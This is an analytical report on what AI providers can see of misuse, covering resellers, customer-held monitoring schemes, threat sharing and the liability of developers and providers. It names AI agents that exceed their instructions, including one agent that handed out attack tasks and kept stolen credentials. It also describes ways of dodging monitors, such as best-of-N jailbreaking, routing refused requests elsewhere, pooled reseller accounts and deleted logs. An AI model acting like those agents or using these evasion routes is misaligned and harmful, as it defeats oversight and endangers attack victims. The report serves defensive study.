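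In this arrangement, only the developer can see the whole product, which is fine if the developer is careful but also suits a dishonest one. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio that ran more than 20 dating apps advertised as fully human. Over two weeks in April 2026, more than 4,700 AI personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Claude wrote about 2.36 million of the personas' messages. The studio also paid real people to make video calls and chat with users, and a small model from another company suggested replies for these workers to send. A third model made profile pictures.

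Each provider had only part of the evidence. A request for three possible replies to a flirtatious message looks ordinary, and so does a request to edit a portrait. Anthropic had the conversations, but it says Claude's instructions resembled those of a normal companion app, and that no single exchange revealed the deception or how the studio made money from it. Anthropic may slightly understate what its monitoring could have caught, since the instructions also told the personas never to admit that they were automated. However, a companion app could give a character the same instruction with its users' full knowledge.

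After Anthropic worked out how the operation fitted together, it shared its findings with the other AI companies. Companies can learn from each other this way without any of them having access to all the others' traffic, but one of them must first realise that it has found something worth sharing.

Developers can also choose which requests a provider receives. Anthropic found a platform for life-science researchers that sent sensitive biology questions to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude was likely to refuse them. Such routing makes a provider's statistics harder to interpret. If dangerous requests to Claude fall by half, Anthropic's safeguards may have discouraged people from making them, or people may be sending them to another model.

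### Access through a reseller

Resellers buy access to a model and sell it on. Some, like OpenRouter, do this openly, while others break the provider's rules. For instance, Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but proxy services there resell it through accounts that use false identities and stolen payment cards.

The provider of a resold model receives every word of the request, because its computers run the model. But it doesn't know who is asking, because the account, payment card and network address may all belong to the reseller. Anthropic describes one account that looked like a single user but was relaying messages for more than a dozen unrelated customers. They exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, and one of them used it to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes the smallpox virus.

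Sharing an account disrupts the kind of pattern detection that works on a single user. Take the earlier example of five questions that are harmless separately but suspicious together. Suppose that any innocent customer has a 2% chance of asking each one, and that the questions and customers are independent. If *n* innocent customers share an account, then

chance that the account contains all five questions = (1 − 0.98ⁿ)⁵.

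For one customer, the chance is about 1 in 300 million, so the combination would be a strong warning sign. For twelve customers, it is about 1 in 2,200. For a hundred, it is 49%, so the combination is almost useless for judging whether any one customer is dangerous, and a ban would cut off all hundred.

Large resellers also spread their traffic across many accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Such networks use both Anthropic's API and cloud platforms. Anthropic can't read prompts sent through a platform such as Bedrock, so even after it finds a network, it may have only part of the traffic.

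Sometimes the end users don't know that a reseller is involved. Anthropic says that Moonshot AI, a Chinese company that makes the Kimi models, passed almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days and showed the customers Claude's answers as if they came from Kimi. One customer, an engineer at a large state-owned company in China, unknowingly exposed internal code and working passwords to an American company. Anthropic therefore saw data that neither the engineer nor his employer had agreed to share with it.

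These are Anthropic's findings about companies that compete with it, and they cover only the resale it detected. Kristy Loke, an AI governance researcher quoted in Tom's Hardware, thinks American companies' warnings about AI risk reflect commercial anxiety as well as real concern. Her view is a reason for some caution about how Anthropic portrays its rivals' motives, but less of a reason to doubt that resellers hide their customers, since the buyers pay to be hidden.

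Providers can get some of the missing information from metadata. Anthropic linked accounts that shared payment methods, traffic patterns or related network addresses, and other companies sometimes confirmed seeing the same groups. Anthropic now tries to trace a network to the organisation behind it instead of banning accounts one at a time. When it suspects resale, it can ask the account holder to prove their identity.

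None of this solves the problem for long. After Anthropic banned the accounts behind the biology platform in May 2026, the operator was back within days. Identity checks also fail when an attacker uses a real customer's account. In another case, criminals stole an API key from a company they had hacked and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so a check on the account would have found a legitimate business.

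An honest reseller could help by passing on a separate identifier for each customer, as OpenAI asks developers to do for their end users, but an illegal one has no reason to. In their November warning, the NCSC officials said attackers were combining automated hacking tools with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", according to Johnson. Stricter identity checks may drive some attackers away from resellers, but those attackers can switch to an open-weight model, and then the provider will no longer receive their requests, even anonymously.

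## Attempts to extend the provider's view

A provider can change the terms for its own models, but no contract lets it monitor a model on someone else's private server. In June 2026 Anthropic began requiring businesses that used its strongest models to accept having their prompts stored for 30 days. By September both Anthropic and OpenAI had announced forms of customer-held monitoring, in which the logs stay under the customer's control and the provider's software scans them for misuse.

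### Anthropic's 30-day rule

The rule took effect on 9 June 2026 and first applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable has extra safeguards, mainly for biology and computer security. It is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the 30-day retention period on every platform that offers these models, including Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. Anthropic's *Covered Models* now also lists the 5.1 and 5.2 versions of both.

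The rule changed nothing for customers who already allowed retention. Organisations with zero data retention (ZDR) could keep it for older models but had to turn on retention wherever they wanted to use the new ones.

Anthropic's reason was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each attempt has a chance *p* of success and the attempts are independent, then after *n* of them

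chance that at least one works = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who makes 500 attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

A provider could still notice this attack without keeping any text, because most of the variations fail and hundreds of blocked requests from one account are suspicious whatever they contain. Stored text matters more when every step looks legitimate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026) mentions an operation against roughly 50 organisations, which Anthropic described in a September threat report. An AI agent handed parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. A classifier that judged each agent's task separately could have missed the connection between the tasks.

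Anthropic also limited who could read the stored conversations. Its staff can't open them by default. If an automated system flags something, one of a small group of approved reviewers may look at it. That access is recorded, and the reviewer can't alter the record.

In addition to the rule's storage requirement, AWS at first made Amazon Bedrock customers turn on the data-sharing setting that let it pass their prompts to Anthropic. Until AWS dropped the data-sharing requirement, a company that had chosen Bedrock because Anthropic couldn't read its traffic had to give up that privacy or stay with an older model.

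### Why customers objected

Metz writes in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that customers complained on social media. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms could not adopt the models because storing proprietary data would violate privacy frameworks and the GDPR. That overstates the law, since the GDPR lets a supplier hold personal data for a limited time if it has a legal basis and a suitable contract.

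But those contracts take a lot of work to set up. Businesses told Anthropic that whenever they add a company that holds sensitive data, they have to notify their own customers and update their agreements. Security analysts at Securosis had made much the same point about the Bedrock setting. Some businesses must also follow rules about who may see privileged legal documents or drug-safety reports, and those rules would not allow an Anthropic reviewer to see them.

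In an August risk report that Axios quoted, Anthropic had predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. But it called retention essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI instead previewed Private Safety Processing on 19 August, presenting it as a way to keep offering zero data retention on its most advanced models. It began rolling the system out to API customers in phases on 22 September and has published a technical white paper and an implementation guide. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective, summarises the guide.

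The customer first sets up storage in its own Amazon or Microsoft cloud account. When its software sends a request, OpenAI's model answers and classifiers score the exchange, as they do under ordinary ZDR. If a classifier refers the exchange for further checks, or a sampling policy selects it, OpenAI's system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's storage, where they expire after 30 days. OpenAI keeps an index entry showing where the exchange is stored, but no copy. If the customer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key alone can't decrypt the record.

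OpenAI's automated systems can then examine related exchanges together. If they find a risk, the customer gets the full alert, while OpenAI's staff learn only its category and severity, which they use to decide whether to act against the account. The customer investigates with its own records and can appeal by sending OpenAI the relevant text. A law firm might then have to hand over the kind of document it had used ZDR to protect, so some customers may find it easier to accept a mistaken penalty than to contest it.

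Storing only selected exchanges is good for privacy but could split up the evidence. In the earlier example, someone planning a break-in asked five questions that were harmless separately. If no classifier refers any of them and the sampling policy picks one exchange in ten at random, the chance of keeping all five is 1 in 100,000, and the chance of keeping at least two is about 8%. The system would keep much more of the evidence if a classifier referred every question about computer security, whether or not it looked harmful. Its value depends on how readily the classifiers refer innocent-looking text, and on whether the sampling follows particular accounts or picks exchanges at random.

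OpenAI has also reserved the right to withdraw ZDR from particular customers for particular models after written notice. Its documentation describes two replacements, which are easy to confuse with the customer-held version.

| Arrangement | When it applies | Where stored text sits | Whether OpenAI's staff may read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZDR with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI has approved the customer, who supplies storage | The customer's cloud account | No, unless the customer shares it |
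| Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | OpenAI has made a model ineligible for the customer's ZDR | OpenAI's computers, encrypted | Only if the law requires it |
| Safety Retention | OpenAI needs to investigate or prevent severe risks | OpenAI may keep flagged text | Yes, if a classifier has flagged it |

The exception for suspected images of child sexual abuse applies under both ZDR and Private Retention. Private Retention and Safety Retention work with only three of OpenAI's endpoints, all of which generate answers to ordinary requests. Neither works with the interface for live spoken conversation, so neither would cover a tutor that talked to pupils through it.

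### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced its own system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, on 1 September, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview. It had probably been designing the system for some time. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes consultations with more than 100 businesses, including Mastercard, Salesforce and a group representing the security chiefs of the largest US banks.

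The 30-day requirement remains, despite CX Today's headline, but the customer can now keep the data. Anthropic transfers each prompt and answer to storage that the customer controls and promptly deletes the temporary copy. The customer can hold the encryption keys, decide who has access and log every use. Customer-controlled storage, customer-held keys and fully automated review are separate options.

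Software from Anthropic then scans the stored traffic. Jon Turow, Anthropic's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that the software runs occasional 15-minute scans. It looks for attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, signs of stolen credentials, and agents that exceed their instructions, for instance by breaking into a database. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs these safeguards and keeps the data in its own environment.

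If the software finds something, it creates a Safety Case, a report for the customer's security team. According to Abdullahi, in *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta*, the report contains the category of harm, the status of the case and the ID numbers of the flagged transcripts, but not the conversations themselves. The security team uses the IDs to find the transcripts in its own storage, reviews them and reports back to Anthropic. The customer can presumably also use this response to explain a false alarm.

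Anthropic's September announcement emphasised that flags go directly to customers. By November it was clear that Anthropic also receives some information. Turow said that the company receives an alert but can't open the related data, and Abdullahi reports that it receives monitoring metadata.

Anthropic charges nothing for the system, and the model's prices and rate limits stay the same. The customer pays its cloud company for storing and moving the data, which Turow expects to be an "immaterial" expense. That sounds right for text, since a million exchanges of 5,000 characters each take up about 5 gigabytes, which would fit on a cheap memory stick. Staff to read the alerts will cost much more, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the customer now has to provide them.

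The system entered public beta on 23 November for eligible customers. It works on Anthropic's own platform, including the version sold through AWS, and on Bedrock and Google Cloud. Support for Microsoft Foundry is planned but not yet available.

Meanwhile, Anthropic has let eligible customers use Fable with ordinary ZDR, which is hard to reconcile with its statement that retention was essential. For nearly twelve weeks, between the announcement and the beta, those customers could use the powerful models without the monitoring that supposedly justified the June rule. Anthropic still screened their requests one at a time and could withdraw ZDR if someone misused it. It may also have judged that large, known businesses were unlikely to attack anyone. If so, the risk depended on the customer as well as the model, but the original rule treated every customer alike.

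The interim offer covers customers' "own internal business applications", so an investment bank could use it to avoid having Anthropic store its analysts' questions. A homework app for the public doesn't fit that description, although some companies that build products on Claude can arrange with Anthropic to extend ZDR to their business customers. If the two-person company behind the app used Fable on the standard terms, Anthropic would store a child's remarks about wanting to die for at least 30 days.

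### Whether the provider can still read the text

Both companies promise that their staff can't read what the customer stores, but they can't promise the same of their software, because a scanner has to decrypt a conversation to check it. Convective notes that OpenAI's commitment covers "personnel", not systems.

The difference matters because someone could change the scanner's code to report the whole conversation instead of only a category and severity. Customer-held keys help because the customer can withdraw them, and an audit log can record each time the scanner uses them. But the log would show only that the scanner had opened a record, not what it did with the contents.

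The promise still has practical value because a curious employee can't browse the stored conversations, and a thief who breaks into OpenAI's storage won't find them. To get them, someone would have to alter the scanner or steal the data from the customer. But the signal itself can be sensitive. OpenAI might learn something about a small drug company's research from a severe biological alert, even without seeing the conversation.

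Customers could get better protection from remote attestation, in which a computer's hardware issues a signed fingerprint of the software it has loaded. The customer's system compares this with the fingerprint of a version that independent experts have examined and releases the decryption key only if the two match. Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds this kind of infrastructure, argues in *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption and attestation can give stronger guarantees than a company's policies alone.

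Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the unsolved problems. Updates are particularly difficult for a misuse scanner because it has to keep up with attackers' changing methods. Each new version has a new fingerprint, so someone must inspect it before customers can rely on it. Customers who approve every update automatically are trusting the company again, but if they wait a month for an inspection, the scanner may miss the newest attacks.

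Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, similarly says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that OpenAI's design is entirely feasible, but he thinks the hard part is verifying it. He adds that no system can detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information, so the main question is who holds that information.

Private Safety Processing protects conversations after the model has answered, but OpenAI's computers still hold the text in readable form while the model is working on a prompt. A second project, Private Inference, is meant to protect the text during that step. *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced on 25 November that a small group of business customers was testing it. The model runs inside isolated hardware that outsiders can check by attestation. The chip must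 still decrypt the prompt to process it, but in theory nobody operating the machine, including OpenAI's engineers, can look inside. OpenAI hasn't given a date for general release.

If Private Inference works, OpenAI will see less of the traffic on its own API, where it now has the most visibility. Safety classifiers would have to run inside the sealed hardware and send out only limited signals. OpenAI would have to rely on those signals even while answering a request.

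### When a customer deletes the logs or ignores an alert

OpenAI requires customers that own the storage to configure it to keep records for the full 30 days, but a customer's administrator could change the setting or delete a file. Because OpenAI keeps an index, it could presumably notice a missing record and end the arrangement, but it couldn't recover the text. Someone who already had what they needed for an attack might accept losing the account.

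Ignoring an alert is less effective, because the provider also receives a signal. But the provider then has very little information for deciding whether to act. Suppose OpenAI learns that a hospital's account has triggered a severe cyber alert, and the hospital doesn't reply. Its security staff may be testing their own network, or a criminal may be using a stolen key. Cutting off the account could disrupt the hospital over a false alarm, but waiting could allow an attack to continue.

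A customer's reply doesn't always settle whose firewall was involved, because a company that attacked someone else's can claim it was testing its own. Under Anthropic's original rule, a reviewer could open the conversation and look for signs of whose firewall it was, but the new system requires Anthropic to ask the customer.

Customer-held monitoring therefore works best when the customer is also a victim of the misuse. A bank wants to know if a thief has taken its API key, an employee is misusing its account or an agent has started breaking into databases. Its security team can also judge the evidence better than Anthropic could, because the team knows which systems belong to the bank and which tests the bank has authorised. Anthropic says some of the attempted misuse it has seen involved stolen or misused business credentials, which are hard to detect without monitoring traffic.

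The arrangement works worst when the customer itself is set up for misuse, like the dating-app studio that Anthropic found in April. The main protection against such customers is to decide carefully who is eligible. OpenAI approves each ZDR customer, and Anthropic has developed its system with banks and large companies. But a trustworthy company can still have untrustworthy customers. If Anthropic extends the arrangement to firms that resell Claude inside their products, the security team that receives an alert may know little more about the end user than Anthropic does.

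Comparisons between customers also become harder. An attacker with keys stolen from ten companies can divide the work among them. When Anthropic held all the logs, its software could search them together. If each company's logs are kept in a separate account with its own keys, Anthropic may have to compare alerts instead, and it will have none to compare if each part of the attack looks harmless. The software could pass a coded summary of behaviour from one customer to another, but that would reveal more than a category and a severity, and customers would probably want to know what the summary contained.

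A company with no security team gains little from any of this. The homework app's two developers would have to set up the storage, manage the keys and read Safety Cases about cyberattacks. Anthropic's software would not look for messages like the girl's about fractions, so they would still need a moderation tool and someone to act on its scores.

### Threat reports between companies

Customer-held monitoring covers only a provider's own models. It can cover them on a cloud platform if the cloud company takes part, but it can't cover an open-weight model on a developer's server. A provider has to rely on reports from others to learn about that traffic or about a customer's use of a competitor's model.

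One way for a provider to learn about threats it hasn't seen is through other providers. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, gives them a formal channel. In 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced models. A useful warning might describe a new way around safeguards, or list the network addresses and payment details that a group uses to open accounts. The recipient can search its own records for matches without receiving anyone's conversations.

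Anthropic's warning to other companies about the dating-app studio shows how such sharing can help. If three providers each had an independent 20% chance of noticing an operation like this, sharing what they found would raise each provider's chance of learning of it to 49%. In practice the improvement would be smaller, because each provider has only a fragment and they use similar methods, so they will often miss the same things.

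Companies also have reasons not to share reports. A report can reveal a weakness in the sender's product to its rivals, and privacy law limits what the sender can disclose about individual users. The members who signed the 2025 agreement were all American, so the agreement did not include the Chinese makers of many popular open-weight models.

Customer-held monitoring could make these warnings less detailed. A provider that has read a conversation can explain to others how an attack worked. If it knows only that a customer triggered a severe cyber alert, it has little to pass on until the customer shares the transcript. Anthropic and OpenAI could ask customers to contribute such details, with names and confidential material removed, but lawyers for a bank that has just discovered a break-in may advise against it.

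Shared reports help detect misuse of self-run models only indirectly. If a criminal group tries a provider's model first and then moves to its own server, other companies can recognise the addresses or methods from the earlier attempt. If the group never used a monitored service, providers have nothing to report. Victims may still report the attack, but they may not be able to tell which model the group used.

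### Incident reports from developers

Developers can report on any model, including one they run themselves, because they hold the conversations and know what their product did with them. If the homework app answered a suicidal child with a hint about denominators, its developer could tell the provider how the message scored, which instructions the model had received and whether anyone saw the alert, information that no provider's log contains in full.

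Customers of Private Safety Processing can choose to share information with OpenAI to support an investigation into abuse. But a developer may fear that reporting a serious failure will lead to a lawsuit or the loss of its account or customers. It also has to notice the failure first. Companies that read their alerts are the most likely to report, so a provider that relied on reports would learn more about its careful customers than its careless ones.

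Aviation has reduced the first problem by separating reporting from punishment. In the United States, pilots can send confidential accounts of mistakes to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if they report promptly. Providers could make a similar promise to developers who report early and fix the fault. This scheme would be harder to run because app developers, unlike pilots, don't need a licence. A provider also couldn't promise that a regulator or a grieving family would be equally lenient.

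A report about an open-weight model can't lead to the same remedy, because the maker has no account to suspend and can't repair the copies people have downloaded. The maker can warn other developers, publish a better policy for a moderation model or change the next version. These steps would still help a developer who had installed the model in good faith and didn't know about the fault.

Journalists and members of the public also report incidents. The public AI Incident Database draws heavily on news coverage. It can show that a type of failure happens, but not how often, because nobody knows how many conversations went well or how many bad ones went unreported.

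### Testing products from outside

A tester can buy a product and talk to it, as consumer groups did with AI toys in 2025. This requires no access to logs, so it works whether the product uses a closed model, an open-weight model on a private server or several models combined. A provider could test its customers' products this way for the price of a subscription.

Testing also reveals things a provider can't learn from its API. A tester could create an account for an invented thirteen-year-old, type "I can't do this, I want to die" and see whether the app showed a helpline, an error or another arithmetic problem. The tester still wouldn't know whether a teacher had received an alert, unless the school or developer cooperated.

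Rare failures are difficult to find. If a tester holds 200 independent conversations and sees no failures, the app could still fail in up to 1.5% of such conversations. At any higher rate, the tester would have had at least a 95% chance of seeing a failure. An app with 100,000 similar conversations a day could pass this test and still fail in up to 1,500 of them. Testers are more likely to find failures if they concentrate on dangerous subjects and long conversations, but their results are then a less reliable guide to how often ordinary users will meet the problem.

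Testers mostly cannot detect misuse by the developer's own staff. They have no access to a hacking group's private server, and a fraudulent dating app may seem genuine to a tester who doesn't know that its members are automated. Even for an honest product, test results can go out of date quickly, because the developer may change the model, its instructions or the moderation threshold without buyers noticing.

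## What contracts and the law ask of providers and developers

A provider might learn from its own logs, a customer's alert or its own testing that an app is failing. Contracts and the law determine whether the provider then has to act, and who pays if a child has already been harmed. The contracts make the developer responsible for almost everything. The law is less settled, and some of it could make the provider pay too.

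### What developers promise

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) forbid anyone to use its services to promote or facilitate suicide or self-harm, or to expose minors to graphic self-harm, sexual or violent content. These rules bind developers as well as end users. The policies mention that OpenAI gives developers moderation tools, but they don't require developers to use any. The homework app's developer can therefore skip the free endpoint without breaking a rule, but would break one if the tutor showed a pupil forbidden content.

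The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement holds developers responsible for all activity under their account, including what end users do through their app. Developers must get a parent's consent before letting a minor use the service, and they alone must judge whether an answer is appropriate for their purpose. According to ConductAtlas (2026), a newer version took effect on 1 January 2026. OpenAI's agreement for US government buyers has the same clause on end users (OpenAI, 2026). xAI, which makes the Grok models, also holds its business customers responsible and has no direct contract with their end users.

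Under the 2025 terms, the developer also indemnifies OpenAI, so it must pay OpenAI's damages and legal costs if someone sues OpenAI over the developer's app. Suppose the homework app's developer pays OpenAI $9,000 a year, and a pupil's family wins $2 million from OpenAI over the app. OpenAI could claim the $2 million from the developer, plus its lawyers' fees. If the developer sued OpenAI for an ordinary breach of contract, it could recover at most the $9,000 it had paid over the previous twelve months.

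These terms bind only the two companies, so they can't stop the pupil's family from suing OpenAI. An indemnity from a two-person company is also worth only what those two people can pay, so OpenAI would probably bear most of the $2 million itself.

In return, OpenAI indemnifies customers, but only against claims that an output infringes someone's intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), customers lose this indemnity if they "disabled, ignored, or did not use" the relevant filters or safety features. This is OpenAI's closest equivalent to a financial penalty for neglecting a safety tool, and it protects copyright owners. OpenAI has never promised to cover injuries to users, so a developer who ignored a child's self-harm score has no such coverage to lose.

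A provider can suspend a developer for breaking its policies, but it has to find out about the violation first. OpenAI used to review apps before they launched. In October 2022 it stopped making developers wait for approval, and two weeks later it stopped requiring them to register their apps. Instead, it would look for violations with "a combination of automated and manual methods". Since 20 November 2026 it has again required prior approval, but only for platforms that give other people direct access to its models, not for ordinary apps built on them.

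### Less monitoring, more responsibility

OpenAI chose to monitor traffic instead of vetting apps, but customers with zero data retention (ZDR) or Modified Abuse Monitoring keep most of their content out of OpenAI's logs. In exchange, it makes them responsible for "ensuring their users abide by" its policies and for meeting any moderation and reporting duties that the law imposes.

The ordinary agreement already makes a developer responsible for its users' behaviour after the fact. "Ensuring" suggests acting beforehand, such as by checking messages and responding to alerts. OpenAI doesn't specify any required steps, tools, thresholds or staffing levels, and no developer can guarantee how thousands of strangers will behave. In a dispute, the two sides would probably argue about whether the developer had taken reasonable steps.

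If an adult entices a child in writing through a ZDR customer's app, OpenAI has no copy of the conversation to report. The developer must report it if the developer counts as an online service under the US reporting statute and learns what happened. This duty comes from the statute, and OpenAI warns customers in its reporting clause not to expect OpenAI to perform it for them. If a ZDR customer also deletes its own logs, the police may have no record of the conversation.

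### Control, knowledge and benefit

A contract between OpenAI and a developer can't settle what OpenAI owes a girl who typed into the developer's app that she wanted to die. People usually give three reasons for holding a company responsible for harm that came through another company's product: it could have prevented the harm, it knew about it, or it made money from it. The strength of each reason depends on what went wrong.

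If a developer never calls the free safety tool, the provider still controls the model. It can train the model to answer "I want to die" with care instead of a math hint, or turn on a default filter, as Microsoft does. It can't control whether anyone at the app company reads alerts. It also knows very little about the developer's safeguards, because an account that never calls OpenAI's endpoint may be using Google's filter. The provider therefore bears some responsibility for a bad answer but hardly any for the missing alert.

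Another developer calls the tool but acts only on self-harm scores above 0.99, which almost no message reaches. The provider's computers might score the girl's message at 0.7 and return that number, and the developer's software would do nothing. The threshold is in that software, and OpenAI keeps no log of moderation calls, so it would be wrong to say that the provider knew and did nothing. But the provider controls the guidance it publishes, and Hartmann and colleagues have already asked providers for better advice on thresholds. If the provider offered no such advice, it would share the blame for a foolish setting.

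A careful developer may set a sensible threshold and have a counsellor waiting, but the tool may still give a suicidal child's message a score of 0.02, too low to flag. The provider's responsibility is greatest in this case, because only the provider could have improved the classifier. A miss doesn't prove that it did anything wrong, since a tool that catches 90% of harmful messages will miss one in ten. The provider would be at fault if it knew that the classifier failed on, say, Ukrainian slang and didn't tell developers, or if it released an upgrade without testing it. The developer would share the fault if it had relied on one classifier as its only protection for suicidal children.

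The provider is therefore most exposed to liability when its customer has been most careful. The provider earns about the same from the model in all these cases, so its benefit does little to distinguish them. That benefit is more useful as a reason to make providers contribute to compensation than as a way to decide who was at fault.

### Whether it pays not to look

If knowledge makes a provider responsible, the provider has a reason to avoid it, or to "play dumb", as Javadi and colleagues put it.

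American law on aiding and abetting gives companies some reason not to investigate their customers, because an investigation can become evidence that the company knew about a wrong. A company that helps someone else commit a wrong is liable only if it actually knew about it, and carelessness in not knowing isn't enough. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling in a lawsuit over a teenager's death, cites several bank cases on this point. In one, a bank's own fraud investigator had quickly found unusual activity in the accounts of a customer who was running a Ponzi scheme, and an appeals court accepted that the bank might have known. In another, a bank had disregarded "red flags" on an account and hadn't investigated, and the court held that this didn't establish knowledge.

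Suppose ten of a provider's customers run dangerous apps. If the provider monitors them, it finds all ten and gets eight fixed, but it is too slow with the other two. Under a rule of actual knowledge, it could be liable for the harm from those two. If it never looks, all ten apps go on doing harm, and under the same rule it is liable for none of them. Under a rule based on what a reasonable provider would have discovered, the provider that never looked could be liable for all ten.

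Negligence law is closer to the second rule, because liability depends partly on whether a risk was foreseeable. Strict product liability doesn't require knowledge of the defect. Refusing to look therefore protects a provider against only some claims, and the provider loses the chance to stop the harm that would lead to the others.

Lawmakers have addressed a similar problem for online services. CompuServe, which didn't moderate its users' posts, escaped liability in 1991. In 1995, a New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of its users' posts, partly because it moderated them. Congress responded in 1996 with Section 230, which protects online services from liability for other people's content and for removing material in good faith. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, online services also don't lose their legal protection merely because they voluntarily search for illegal content.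 Neither law clearly covers a provider whose own model wrote the harmful text.

A narrower rule could work for AI providers, under which discovering misuse would count against a provider only if it failed to act within a reasonable time. Customer-held monitoring makes this rule harder to apply because the provider learns only an alert's category and severity. That information is enough to oblige the provider to ask the customer about the alert, but probably not enough to prove that the provider knew what was in the conversation.

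### Google and the *Garcia* case

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to invented characters on the app Character.AI and died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The founders had worked on language models at Google before starting the company, and Google rehired them in August 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion licensing deal.

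Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app. In May 2025 the court refused to dismiss the claims against Google. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and considers only whether they would justify a claim, so the court didn't decide whether Google was liable.

One claim treated Google as a component maker. Under Florida law, a component maker is liable if its part was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable for a part that wasn't defective if it substantially participated in building the part into the product, and that made the product defective. Garcia alleged that Google had contributed AI technology and intellectual property to the app, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's computing services. The court found these allegations sufficient. It compared the case with one in which a company's work designing car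 seats with the carmaker Saturn didn't count as substantial participation.

A provider that sells the same API to everyone looks more like the seat company than like Google. It supplies a component, since its model writes the answers, but it doesn't help design the homework app. Someone suing it would have an easier case if the model itself were defective, or if the provider's engineers had written the tutor's instructions or chosen its thresholds. This gives the provider an incentive to help developers less, even though closer help could make the app safer.

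The court also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Google's employees had researched the dangers of an earlier model, which she said the app was based on, and the court thought this could show actual knowledge. The Supreme Court had found in 2023 that Twitter didn't substantially assist the terrorist group ISIS merely by offering it the same platform as everyone else. The court distinguished Google's services from Twitter's because Garcia alleged that Google had tailored them to Character Technologies. Most API customers get the standard product, so this claim would be hard to bring against their provider.

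Developers have more to worry about. The court treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and of any way to report problems, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. A missing moderation tool or an alert sent to an unread inbox seems to be the same kind of design fault. Florida law doesn't normally require a company to prevent the suicide of someone who isn't in its custody, but the court held that a company must take precautions when it releases a product with a foreseeable risk that it can control.

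Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and told Law360 that it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it" (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). Goldman pointed out in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the court couldn't yet consider evidence of what Google or Character Technologies had done to fix the problems Google's staff had found. Such evidence might have shown that Google thought the app was safe.

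The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, so no court will weigh that evidence unless somebody reopens the case. The court dismissed the lawsuit and gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or ask to resume, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* reports that a court filing lists Google and both founders among the parties to the agreement. The companies also settled cases in Colorado, New York and Texas. The filings disclosed no terms, according to Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026), so it isn't clear how the companies divided the cost.

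*Garcia* therefore shows that a claim against a company behind an app can survive an early challenge, but not that it would win. The ruling also came from a trial court, so it doesn't bind other courts.

### When a free safety service fails

A different American rule fits free moderation tools more closely. Section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of the common law that many state courts follow, covers anyone who undertakes, "gratuitously or for consideration", to provide a service to one person that they should recognise as necessary to protect another. Someone who performs the service carelessly can be liable for physical harm to that other person if their carelessness increased the risk, if they had taken over a duty that their customer owed to the victim, or if someone relied on them.

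Florida's Supreme Court applied the rule in 2003 in *Clay Electric v. Johnson*. A truck had killed a boy who was walking to his school bus stop in the dark, and his family blamed an electricity company that had a contract to maintain the street lights. The court allowed the family to sue the company, though the boy had no contract with it. A moderation tool is similar in that one company provides it to another to protect people who have probably never heard of it, and providing the tool for free is not a defence.

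The rule wouldn't help a pupil if the app's developer never used the tool, since nobody had relied on it and the provider hadn't performed any service for that app. It usually wouldn't help either if the tool returned a high score and the developer ignored it, because the provider did its part properly. A family could still argue that the provider's advice had led the developer to choose a useless threshold.

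It applies best when the tool misses something. Suppose the developer cancels a paid filter because OpenAI's free one seems good enough, and then the free one fails to flag a suicidal message. The developer has relied on OpenAI, but the user's family would still have to prove that OpenAI was careless, and an ordinary miss isn't carelessness. The family would have a stronger case if an upgrade had made the classifier much worse at detecting suicidal intent, and OpenAI had either failed to run an obvious test or seen the problem and told nobody.

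OpenAI can also limit what it undertakes, and it does so by warning developers that scores are only one input and may change with upgrades. A developer who received that warning can't easily claim to have relied on the tool for everything. But nobody warned the girl's parents, and if the app had advertised "AI safety monitoring" to them, they might claim to have relied on it.

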